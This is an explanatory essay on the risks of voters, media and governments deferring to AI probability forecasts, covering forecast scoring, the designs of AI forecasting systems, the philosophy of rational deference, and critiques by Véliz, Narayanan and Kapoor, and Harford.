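# Risks of societies deferring to AI probability estimates on public questions

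## What an AI probability estimate is and how it reaches the public

An AI probability estimate is a number that an artificial intelligence system gives as the chance of a future event, such as a 70% chance that a governing party loses the next election. Companies now offer such estimates on elections, epidemics and wars for a few dollars a question. By July 2026 the best systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on one standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Low prices and good accuracy encourage people to rely on these estimates, and the risks begin when voters, journalists and governments treat them as final answers to public questions. How serious those risks are depends partly on what the number means, how the system produces it and what happens to it before it reaches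 a voter or a minister.

### What the number means

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date. A single outcome almost never proves a forecast wrong, because events with a 7% chance still happen about one time in fourteen. Testing a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and usually starts with calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen.

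Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful, though. If 30 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who said 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone who wants to know which 30 will happen. Another forecaster might say 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also calibrated, but distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

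The two forecasters get different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The other forecaster averages 0.24 on the forty questions and 0.09 on the sixty, or 0.15 overall. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

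Forecasters like this measure because it gives them no reason to exaggerate or play safe. If the real chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. The second term is due to luck, and skill can't reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so a Brier score of 0.10 is impressive on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they faced the same questions or the scores are corrected for difficulty.

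Even the best forecasting scores are far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that the best human forecasters typically score the same as someone who gave 68.9% to a batch of events that all happened and 31.1% to a batch that all failed to happen. That is a Brier score of just under 0.10.

Those human forecasters are one of two older sources of serious probability estimates. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts and found, as Harford recounts, that they barely beat chance. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, and used the name "superforecasters" for people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The other source is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract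 that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a 70% chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by trading against it, so the price responds quickly to news. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company would release its model Grok 4 just after 4 July, and the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that produces probability forecasts, usually with the help of search and other tools. The hedge fund Bridgewater built one and published its design in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes each stage and reports how much it contributes.

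Producing an estimate starts with writing a usable question, which needs an event, a threshold and a date. Without these, as in "Will we beat the common cold?", people could argue forever about whether the event had happened. Alur and colleagues had a language model merge the title and the small print of each market they studied into one yes-or-no question. Careful wording still leaves gaps. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a deadline of 1 July 2026 and covered only critical infrastructure in G20 countries, yet the answer still depended heavily on what counted as "significant".

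A language model's built-in knowledge stops where its training data stop, so a forecasting system has to fetch newer evidence, such as last week's poll. In Bridgewater's system, several agents, each a separate run of the model, choose their own search queries, basing each new one on the results of the last. In a small sample of 64 live market questions that closed in August 2025, search greatly improved the system's score, from 0.361, which is worse than answering 50% every time, to 0.100.

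After gathering evidence, an agent typically looks for a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened before, and then adjusts it for the specifics of the case. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for fourteen years, which implied a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. The model then allowed for a fast swim at the Paris pool and other small risks, and gave an estimate of 97%.

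A single run of this process is unreliable because the model may miss a key article, use the wrong base rate or produce an odd answer by chance. Bridgewater's system therefore drafts ten forecasts independently. Averaging them helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Alur and colleagues found that having another model read all ten and decide gave worse results than the plain average, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent with a narrower job worked better. It finds the points on which the drafts disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change.

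The last stage is arithmetic. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, probably as a side effect of the training that makes them agreeable to human raters. Bridgewater corrects for this with a formula called Platt scaling, which turns a forecast $p$ into

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73.$$

The formula stretches forecasts away from 50%, so 60% becomes 67% and 10% becomes 2%. On a set of 498 questions, the score improved from 0.118 for a single draft to 0.114 for the average of ten, then to 0.1125 with the supervisor and 0.108 after the stretch. The formula helps on average, but it makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse.

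Other builders make different choices. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the startup Cassi's system as of January 2026. The system splits a question into sub-questions, searches on each, discards stale or irrelevant results, collects forecasts from more than one model and has another model combine them into a single figure. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the figure differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the figure and may adjust it. Cassi doesn't stretch the final figure, because it found that current models are already well calibrated. Elon Musk's company xAI simply averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model and tied with Cassi on the leaderboard.

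The published number therefore depends partly on engineering decisions that its reader never sees. If ten agents agree on 10%, Bridgewater's formula turns that into a published 2%, while Cassi's design could yield something close to 10%. Both designs score well over hundreds of questions, but the difference between 2% and 10% is large for a reader with a single question, and that reader can't tell from the number how it was produced.

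In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried out a system from the company FutureSearch for his post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had launched a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked the system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

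The agreement is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the machines were doing something like what a skilled person does. But it doesn't establish that 7% is right, which nobody can check before 2040, and all three forecasters presumably relied on much the same public evidence. FutureSearch gave a low figure partly because the United States has no routine count of colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. Someone who sees only "7%" would naturally take it as a judgment of the project itself, without knowing that it also reflects this measurement problem.

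### Consulting, weighing and deferring

People can rely on such a number to very different degrees. Someone who consults a forecast looks at it and then makes up their own mind. Alexander did this when he asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement backs. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He admits the estimates jolted him, but he kept his view because he thought the systems hadn't shown they could forecast such unusual questions.

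Weighing a forecast means letting it move one's own estimate by a definite amount. A less accurate forecaster can still deserve some weight if it makes different mistakes. Alur and colleagues combined their AI's estimates with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The blend that best fitted the outcomes gave about a third of the weight to the AI and two thirds to the market, so an AI estimate of 40% and a market price of 70% would combine to 60%. This blend scored 0.106 (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for the market alone and 0.126 for the AI alone.

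Deference means adopting a source's probability as one's own instead of weighing it against other evidence. In the blend, that means giving the source all the weight. Most people defer to weather forecasts and are right to. On another, smaller set of market questions, the same calculation gave the AI 87% of the weight, although the margin of error ran from 42% to 100%. But the sensible weight varies with the type of question, and people who defer by habit don't consider what it should be. They also miss what Harford describes as a large part of the value of forecasting, which comes from experts and decision-makers having to think through the possibilities together.

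A source becomes a de facto authority when enough people and institutions defer to it out of habit or convenience, without any law giving it that role. This takes little persuasion, because looking up an AI's estimate is quicker than doing the analysis. Once colleagues and rivals cite the estimate, discussion starts from it. The burden of proof then shifts to those who depart from it, because an official whose plans turn out wrong has an excuse only if they relied on the familiar figure.

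AI forecasters fit this pattern better than human ones do. Alexander observes that anyone who hires superforecasters has to explain who they are and why they deserve attention. An AI system is a standardised branded product, so if it earns the reputation of a star election forecaster such as Nate Silver, everybody can use it and cite it at once. Alexander also expects that people who dismiss an expert's "11%" as false precision will accept the same figure from a machine, because science fiction has taught them that machines think this way. This is a plausible guess about psychology. Some companies want to be the source that everybody cites. In December 2025 the prediction market Kalshi was seeking to become the most authoritative source of live probabilities for major political and cultural events, according to its chief executive in Mediaite's *CNN Inks Deal With Major Prediction Market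 Backed by Trump Jr*.

### From the model to the public

AI probability estimates reach the public most directly through a chatbot's replies. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* introduced an early bot, FiveThirtyNine, that gave probabilities in answer to questions such as whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election. People no longer need a dedicated bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. But a chatbot may answer a casual question with a single draft and little or no searching, and its figure looks just like one produced by ten agents and a supervisor. The exchange is also private, so nobody else is there to object. In his July essay, Alexander hoped that chatbots would eventually use forecasts to answer political questions. A system asked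 how to vote would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, without recommending one. Voters would then see probability estimates while deciding how to vote.

News outlets show probability estimates to people who did not look for them. In December 2025, CNN agreed to show Kalshi's prices in a live on-air ticker, and its journalists got access to the data for analysis and fact-checking, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). CNN pays nothing for the data. By April 2026, prediction market companies had also made deals with CNBC, Dow Jones, Yahoo Finance and the newsletter platform Substack, according to CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026). A ticker has room for a percentage and a few words, but not the exact terms of the contract.

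These are market prices, not AI estimates, but the two are becoming harder to separate. AI systems now trade on the markets, and one founder told Alexander that his had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. These systems' estimates affect the prices, which then appear on television with no label disclosing the AI's influence. Market prices can also affect AI estimates, since Cassi's system checks its forecasts against market prices and may revise the forecasts. If a viewer sees a market and an AI forecaster agree on 70%, the two estimates may not be independent.

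Official briefings are the least visible route, and the precedents there are forecasts by human crowds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* records that in 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gathered predictions for a US government client on security hotspots including the South China Sea and Syria. RAND's forecasting programme has since closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes making the practice routine by adding crowd forecasts to regular intelligence briefings as a supplement to the analysts' prose. Dashboards would show officials the reasoning and disagreements behind each figure, which is roughly what they need to weigh it and not just accept it. Governments can already get machine forecasts too. The London startup Mantic told UKTN, for *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges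 from stealth with £3m* (2025), that it aimed to supply governments as well as businesses, and its sample question was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

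## The case for relying on AI forecasts

The case for relying on AI starts from the fact that most public argument about the future involves no tested forecasts. Philip Tetlock has long complained that nobody tracks how often pundits are right. A commentator who warns that a war "could well" break out takes credit if it does and escapes blame if it doesn't. An AI forecaster gives a probability and a date, so users can check its record and compare it with a rival's. Alexander made a full argument for relying on such systems when he tried them in July 2026, and much of it would hold even if they never became more accurate than the best human forecasters.

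### Cheap forecasts from a familiar source

Anyone who wants a human superforecaster's view has to find one, usually through a paid company, and then work out in detail what the question means. The research takes weeks and a team can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do this, for a few very important questions. Nobody would do that after reading about a new charity, but plenty of readers might request an AI forecast that takes five minutes and costs $8. Alexander compares the change to going from hiring a scribe and baking a clay tablet to posting a tweet.

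The strongest argument for relying on AI forecasts is that even quite flawed ones can improve on what people use now. A voter usually relies on a headline, a party's claim or a hunch. The low cost of a forecast is a reason to ask for one, but it doesn't show how much weight the answer deserves.

Besides the advantage of a familiar brand, Alexander thinks machines may partly escape the suspicion of political bias that falls on a human who gives a candidate poor odds. Experts lost public trust after a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and he hopes that some very good calls by AI systems over the next several years might gradually bring back something like the attitudes of the 1990s. But a system's reputation can exceed its record. It might earn trust on elections and then get the same trust on questions where nobody has tested it. It also keeps its name when the company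 replaces the underlying model.

AI forecasters can attempt some questions that prediction markets handle badly. Suppose a party is choosing between two nominees, one of them a socialist. A conditional forecast, meaning the probability of one event given that another happens, might give the socialist a 90% chance of winning if nominated and the other candidate 50%. That gap could arise because the party would only nominate a socialist during an economic crisis, when voters would turn against the government anyway. The party needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much its choice would change its chance of winning. A market has no good way to pay out on that, because only one of the nominations happens. A user can ask an AI for the causal forecast, and FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay. But nobody can score the answers, so the system has no track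 record on these questions to justify trusting it.

Some supporters want to go further and make forecasts a public good, funded by grants and open to inspection. Markets and tournaments reward accuracy but give people little reason to explain their forecasts, since a trader with a good argument makes more money by keeping it quiet. AI labour removes that obstacle, because many agents could divide a hard question into research tasks, store the findings for reuse, link each claim to its source and record unsuccessful searches for contrary evidence. Readers could then check the specific step they doubted. Publication would also reach people who would never ask for a forecast, such as a company head whose reputation depends on a plan that the forecast undermines. The proposal is attractive, but it mostly supports weighing forecasts, because readers who check the reasoning aren't fully deferring.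 Those who don't check it benefit only if someone else does.

### Forecasts as a way for AI to hold opinions

Companies generally try to keep their chatbots neutral on contested matters. A chatbot asked for its opinion will at best say it has none, and at worst infer the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it. Alexander thinks this neutrality is mostly right but finds it disappointing, because people are handing more and more of their thinking to systems that can't take a view on the questions where better thinking might matter most. He also expects that AI systems will eventually need to have opinions. Without some planning, those will be the opinions of the company that makes the system, the government that regulates it, or the crowd that can punish the company for unpopular answers.

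Scored forecasting lets developers choose the method that best predicted real events on a benchmark, then apply it to contested questions. If the system gives a high chance of recession under some policy, that estimate comes from a method chosen for its accuracy on other questions, and nobody had to decide which politics the system should have. The same approach would work for private decisions. Someone thinking about marriage could share texts and emails with the system, learn that it puts the chance of divorce within five years at 85%, and still make their own decision.

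Predicting is harder to separate from judging than this suggests. A forecast of unemployment under two presidents may be fair, but the choice to forecast unemployment rather than deportations or carbon emissions can favour one side. Benchmarks also rely on questions that settle fairly soon, whereas many of the fiercest political disagreements are about long-term effects. Alexander himself asks whether the skill carries over to questions such as how mass immigration affects Western society over many decades. He has no doubt that the systems would beat the average person there, but isn't sure they would beat the smart people a reader already trusts.

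### When a source's number should become one's own

Philosophers have a precise account of when deference is rational. Haim Gaifman examined the idea in 1988, and Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, gives the usual formula. Let $C$ be a person's own probabilities and $E$ the expert's. The person defers to the expert if, for any event $A$ and any number $n$,

$$C(A \mid E(A) = n) = n.$$

In words, on learning that the expert puts the event at 70%, the person moves to 70% as well.

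Suppose a person and an expert start with the same outlook, and the expert then learns everything the person knows and more, and reasons correctly from it. If the expert arrives at 70%, the person should too, even without knowing which extra facts the expert found, because any set of facts that would bring the expert to 70% would also bring the person there. The person's own evidence can't justify a further adjustment, because the expert has already counted it. An AI forecaster that has just searched 212 sources can look a lot like this expert.

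The formula doesn't always work for experts who doubt their own expertise. If a source is only 80% sure that it is the best-informed one, a person who is certain that it is can't also match its 80%. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) therefore define deferring to a source as preferring to use its probabilities rather than one's own for any decision one might face. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the source to be more accurate than oneself on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

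This kind of deference doesn't always mean copying the forecaster's number. Suppose, to adapt an example from Dorst and colleagues, that someone thinks the chance of rain is 50% and knows that a forecaster always gives 90% when rain is coming and 20% when it isn't. The forecaster's number is closer to the truth either way, so it is the better one to bet on. But anyone who knows this pattern and hears "90%" should be certain of rain, so copying the 90% would waste information. Dorst and colleagues also point out that most deference is limited to particular subjects. People should trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

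A cruder argument relies only on the track record. Under this argument, which Lange (2025) describes and then rejects in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, a person should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a reliably better source, because any compromise between the two risks lowering accuracy. This is too strong as a general rule. In Bridgewater's tests, the market was more accurate than the AI, but a blend of the two beat the market alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the similar point that a decision rule using several calibrated forecasts together may systematically beat every rule that uses only one.

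But blending has its own risks, which is a decent practical argument for simply deferring to the AI. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict. They proved that unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party. The theorem doesn't show that this happens often. Still, Bridgewater had 1,610 questions to help it find the right mixture, while a voter who averages an AI's number with a hunch has no comparable data.

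### What the source has to know

The formal argument requires a source that reasons well and has all of the person's evidence. A good calibration record doesn't show that a source meets either condition. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) cites a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the outcome.

A forecasting programme in India shows how much the second requirement matters. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly probabilities for the local start of the monsoon, which affects when they plant. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. For one region, historical dates give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. That figure is accurate across all years,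 but it is low because in most years the rains have already started by then. A farmer who can see that they haven't should put the chance at 42%, and would be worse off relying on the 9% than receiving no forecast at all.

Aitken and colleagues conclude that people who take forecasts at face value are sure to benefit only if the forecasts are calibrated and include what those people already know. They therefore combined two AI weather models with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect in each week of a season that hadn't yet begun. The AI models alone didn't reliably beat those expectations at longer ranges. The combination did, and its Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better. This is good evidence that a very large public can safely rely on an AI-based forecast. But the forecast also depended on decades of rainfall records and on a crucial local fact that the forecasters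 could build in, and forecasts of a coup or a hospital crisis rarely have either advantage.

Much local knowledge never reaches the forecaster. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance of a bed shortage at each of a hundred hospitals, and seventy of them run short. At fifty of the hospitals, the manager had private reasons to worry, and 45 of those ran short. At the other fifty, 25 did. The AI is perfectly calibrated, but the managers with reasons to worry should have used 90%, and the others 50%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns of this situation, in which trusting the model over one's own information leads to a worse decision.

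Common sense can't always fix the problem either. A manager using common sense would be more willing to act when the AI's probability or their own rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in some situations every policy of this kind falls short of the best one, even with a perfectly calibrated AI. Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. That could work for a doctor with a dedicated tool, but a single figure on a news ticker can't be adjusted to what each viewer knows. For people with no relevant information of their own, the best use of a calibrated number is to act on it. The formal case for deference is strongest for these people, and most voters are in roughly that position on most foreign wars.

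### Markets of AI forecasters

AI forecasters may disagree, with one predicting that a candidate will be a great president and another that the same candidate will be terrible. Alexander hopes such disagreements will be rare, but he thinks they could arise if a company biased its system, a government forced it to, or the training data introduced a slant despite everyone's efforts. He proposes letting AI forecasters trade against each other in prediction markets. The one that wins money from the others has shown that it deserves attention. People can also use the market price, which combines the forecasters' opinions, so they don't have to trust any single model.

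Current prediction markets have too little money on most questions to make serious research worthwhile for skilled people. AI makes that research almost free, so hundreds of agents could bet on each question, and ordinary people could submit their own questions. Alexander expects markets to matter less for their accuracy, since anyone's favourite AI will be accurate enough, and more as a common reference for people who trust different systems.

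Prediction markets may add little accuracy over simpler methods. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a newsletter reply, mentions a study of football games, baseball games and Hollywood box office revenue in which prediction markets only narrowly beat polls and very simple statistical models. An average of several AI forecasts might be nearly as accurate as a market. But someone would have to choose which systems to include, whereas anyone willing to risk money can take part in a market.

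The proposal also needs funding. Equally good bots can't all profit from trading with each other, and questions about pension reform won't attract many careless gamblers. With little trading, the best offer to buy might be 20 cents and the best offer to sell 80 cents, which leaves the public without a usable estimate. A subsidy could fix that, but it wouldn't help if all the bots made the same mistake, because none of them would then bet against the price.

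### What the supporters doubt

Alexander didn't follow his own advice when he set aside the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for an AI treaty between the United States and China. He had some grounds for this, since AI experts, including people from his own movement, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

Lange offers a rule that would partly excuse Alexander for rejecting the treaty forecasts. People should defer by default to a proven system, except in four cases: the question is outside the system's tested domain, the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly missed. The treaty fits the first case and arguably the third. But almost anyone can find an exception that fits a forecast they dislike, and Alexander's movement had put a lot of money and energy into the treaty. He concedes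 that it's "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time their forecasts really conflicted with his worldview. His exception would be more convincing if he had stated it before seeing the forecasts.

Even if he had accepted the 1% estimate, he wouldn't have had to give up. A small chance of a very good outcome can be worth paying for, and a donor mainly needs to know how much the money would raise that chance. The treaty forecast didn't estimate this causal effect.

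He is also pessimistic about how many people will listen to AI forecasts. Governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that adding an AI expert will change much. He sees technically skilled people post claims on Twitter that they could have corrected by briefly asking a chatbot, sometimes one they are helping to build. He expects businesses to use forecasts sooner, asking how much a new product line would make before they start it, and political consultants to ask how an advertisement would affect their candidate's chances. In government, he imagines defence analysts adding a forecast to their slides to show that their fighter jet is more likely to be used than a competing design.

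## The case against a single forecasting authority

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks much public prediction does more than describe the future, as when an analyst adds a probability to a slide to help sell a fighter jet. In her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, she compares technology companies to the oracles and astrologers who once advised rulers. Other critics don't object to forecasting itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can get much better at it than trained people, and Harford worries about what people lose when they stop doing it themselves. AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, but all of these objections could still hold.

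### Forecasts as a form of power

Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, argues that there can be facts only about what has already happened, so a prediction is an educated guess at best and often a bid for power. She regards a technology executive's announcement that everyone will soon use AI for everything as a sales pitch. She borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people use some sentences to change the world instead of describing it, as when an official marries a couple. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast interview, she says that even "it's going to rain" works partly as advice to take an umbrella.

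The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a hostile review of Véliz, objects that some statements about tomorrow are plainly true, such as that two plus two will still equal four. That example doesn't help much with elections. A better answer to Véliz is that a probability forecast gives the chance of an event without stating that it will happen, and the forecaster's past record is a fact like any other. Véliz's warning still applies to anyone who takes a 70% forecast to mean that the event will happen.

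Véliz's stronger point is that people, unlike rain, respond to predictions about them. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast episode named after her book, she describes a job applicant whose prospective employers all use much the same screening algorithm. If it rates the applicant unemployable, they all say no, and the applicant's unemployment then counts as proof that the algorithm was accurate.

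Supporters' best argument for trusting an AI forecaster is its track record, but a record is evidence of foresight only if the forecasts didn't help to cause the outcomes. If donors, reporters and party officials all follow a forecaster, a candidate given a low chance of winning can lose money and coverage, and then the election. A forecaster's later record on such questions therefore becomes weaker evidence of foresight as its authority grows.

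Véliz also sees numbers as a way for officials to avoid blame. On her account, statistics grew largely because bureaucrats, who had neither divine right nor votes, needed a way to justify their decisions. When the pandemic stopped British school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Students protested in the streets and the government backed down. Véliz thinks that case was unusual because the harm was so public. People who lose an opportunity because of an algorithm's prediction usually don't find out, and those who do can't easily prove the prediction wrong.

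Véliz gives another example from legal insurance in Britain, where an insurer might pay for a case only if it has a 51% chance of winning. A wrongdoer can therefore block funding for a claim by making it slightly unlikely to succeed. She adds that many economists once thought it impossible to abolish slavery, and that a society which fought only the battles it expected to win would never have tried. This is a good objection to the 51% rule, but not to the probability estimate itself. A claim for £100,000 with a 40% chance of success is worth £40,000 on average, which easily justifies £10,000 in fees. People who treat a forecast as final may not go on to compare the claim's average value with the fees.

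Véliz's boldest claim is that democracy exists only when nobody knows who will win the election. If predictions about people become more accurate, she thinks, somebody is controlling those people, just as a jailer knows where a prisoner will be tomorrow. This goes too far. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) points out that it would have been ridiculous to call the American presidential elections of 1984 and 1996 coin flips. Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton were heavy favourites, but voters were still free to reject them. Véliz also links the fall of the Roman Republic to an obsession with divination, but she also says that uncertain times drive people to astrologers, so the Republic's troubles may have caused the obsession.

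Véliz recommends that companies prepare for surprises rather than bet on one prediction, because there are no data from the hotter world of the next century. If everyone uses the same predictive tools, everyone also shares a blind spot for rare, enormous events, and the whole system becomes riskier while each user feels safer. Véliz would end predictions about individuals in hiring and the courts but keep predictions about populations for purposes such as public health. Most AI forecasts on public questions would therefore be allowed. But an epidemic forecast can change how the population behaves, so the distinction between individuals and populations doesn't separate harmful predictions from harmless ones.

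The best reply is that preparing for something requires a view of how likely it is. Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the flood is above 10/200, or 5%. A council that refuses to forecast floods still has to decide whether to build the barrier. If it cares only about the money and doesn't build, it is acting as if the chance were below 5%, but nobody can check or dispute that forecast because the council hasn't stated it. Vague forecasts are hardly better, because "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes. Giving up explicit probabilities would not affect the executives Véliz complains about, because their prophecies rarely include any.

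She seems to accept this much. When McBrien asked why people couldn't both prepare and predict, she said she encourages them to do both and checks her weather app every day. The council needs to know which side of 5% the chance lies on, and a few rough estimates from different people might settle that as well as one precise figure. That need is a good reason to state forecasts openly, but it doesn't justify getting them from a single source.

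### How far prediction can go

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, argue more narrowly that social events have a lot of irreducible error, meaning error that no model can remove. Better models get much better results in tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, because the data contain nearly everything needed for the answer. But predicting who will commit a crime depends so much on accidents and unrecorded facts that an elaborate model is barely more accurate than a simple one.

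*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, expects people and organisations to stay in control of AI. It also makes a testable prediction, which a reader quotes on the newsletter AI Snake Oil: AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

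Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$ on an event whose real chance is $q$, because the outcome depends partly on luck. If trained people already estimate $q$ closely, an AI system can be only slightly more accurate. A government that replaced its forecasters with one AI system would then take on the risks of relying on a single source for almost no extra accuracy.

But the size of the irreducible part depends on what the forecaster can find out. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, criticise the standard division of error into reducible and irreducible parts. Suppose polls give a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, so the irreducible squared error averages 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An AI can also read thousands of local reports that no team has time for, and these are equally likely to raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 30%.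 The average then falls to (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, although nothing about the election has changed. It isn't obvious how often such evidence exists for real elections and wars. If it often does, AI forecasts could keep improving well beyond the point where those of human teams stop.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that it will be clear within a year or two whether AI systems will level off at or slightly above the best humans or keep improving until they are far ahead. Parity with the best humans is consistent with both outcomes, so it neither confirms nor refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

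An AI would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim if it beat a team of trained forecasters by a clear margin on several hundred geopolitical questions, with both sides answering at the same time and with access to the same information. The team would have to be free to talk, revise its forecasts and use simple software. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters behind the human score on ForecastBench worked largely alone in July 2024 and updated very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it is right that this isn't the contest Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has invited the leading AI labs to a proper competition and heard nothing back.

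"Meaningfully" also needs a number. An advantage of 0.02 in Brier score seems reasonable, since that is about half the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters in Harford's figures. If the two sides' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.1 in either direction, 400 unrelated questions would be enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.01, and so to detect an advantage of 0.02.

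Presidential elections alone are too infrequent to test whether probability forecasts of them are reliable. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculate that such a test would take decades to millennia. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* replies that forecasters also predict vote margins, which provide more information about a forecast's accuracy than the winner does. That helps, but there is still only one presidential election every four years.

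Forecasts of rare events should be tested separately, because a good average score could easily hide poor performance on them. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting surprises such as revolutions. Suppose researchers test yearly forecasts of revolution in 100 countries for ten years, and ten revolutions occur, one for every hundred forecasts. A forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. A far more useful forecaster, who gives 10% in fifty cases, five of which end in revolution, and about 0.5% in all the others, scores 0.0095. That difference would be too small to notice in an average that also covered ordinary questions about votes and interest rates.

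Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the case for AI forecasts still holds. Irreducible error limits every forecaster, so it is no reason to trust a newspaper columnist over a cheap AI system that only matches a superforecaster. Their argument matters most to an institution that is thinking of closing a good forecasting team.

### What people learn by forecasting

Harford compares getting a forecast from an AI to getting an essay from one. However good the essay is, the person who typed the prompt has missed the thinking that goes into drafting it. Similarly, a health minister who only reads that an epidemic has a 20% chance of overwhelming the hospitals doesn't learn what would go wrong first or which signs to watch for, as they would by spending a morning working that out with doctors.

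The main evidence in *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) is a study by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes. As Harford describes it, they randomly assigned recruits either to a forecasting tournament lasting many months or to a control group that made no forecasts. The forecasters answered questions such as whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. By the end, they had more moderate views on a variety of policies and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

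Random assignment matters here because people who choose to forecast may already be more open-minded. But Good Judgment, which says the tournament lasted two years, reports that the difference appeared among participants who "actively engaged" in it. If strong partisans tended to drop out, the effect would look bigger than it was. The participants also reported their own attitudes, and months of competing for accuracy may have taught them how to sound reasonable.

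The effect has a plausible explanation, though. People who try to explain how a flush toilet works usually discover that they can't. Harford notes that asking them to explain a health-care law is similarly humbling and makes their politics more moderate. Forecasting also makes people imagine being wrong. Someone who expected the British parliament to reject a Brexit deal had to consider how it might accept one. According to the study's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), participants also had to translate stark opinions into probabilities and keep track of their accuracy. People can read an AI's estimate without doing any of this.

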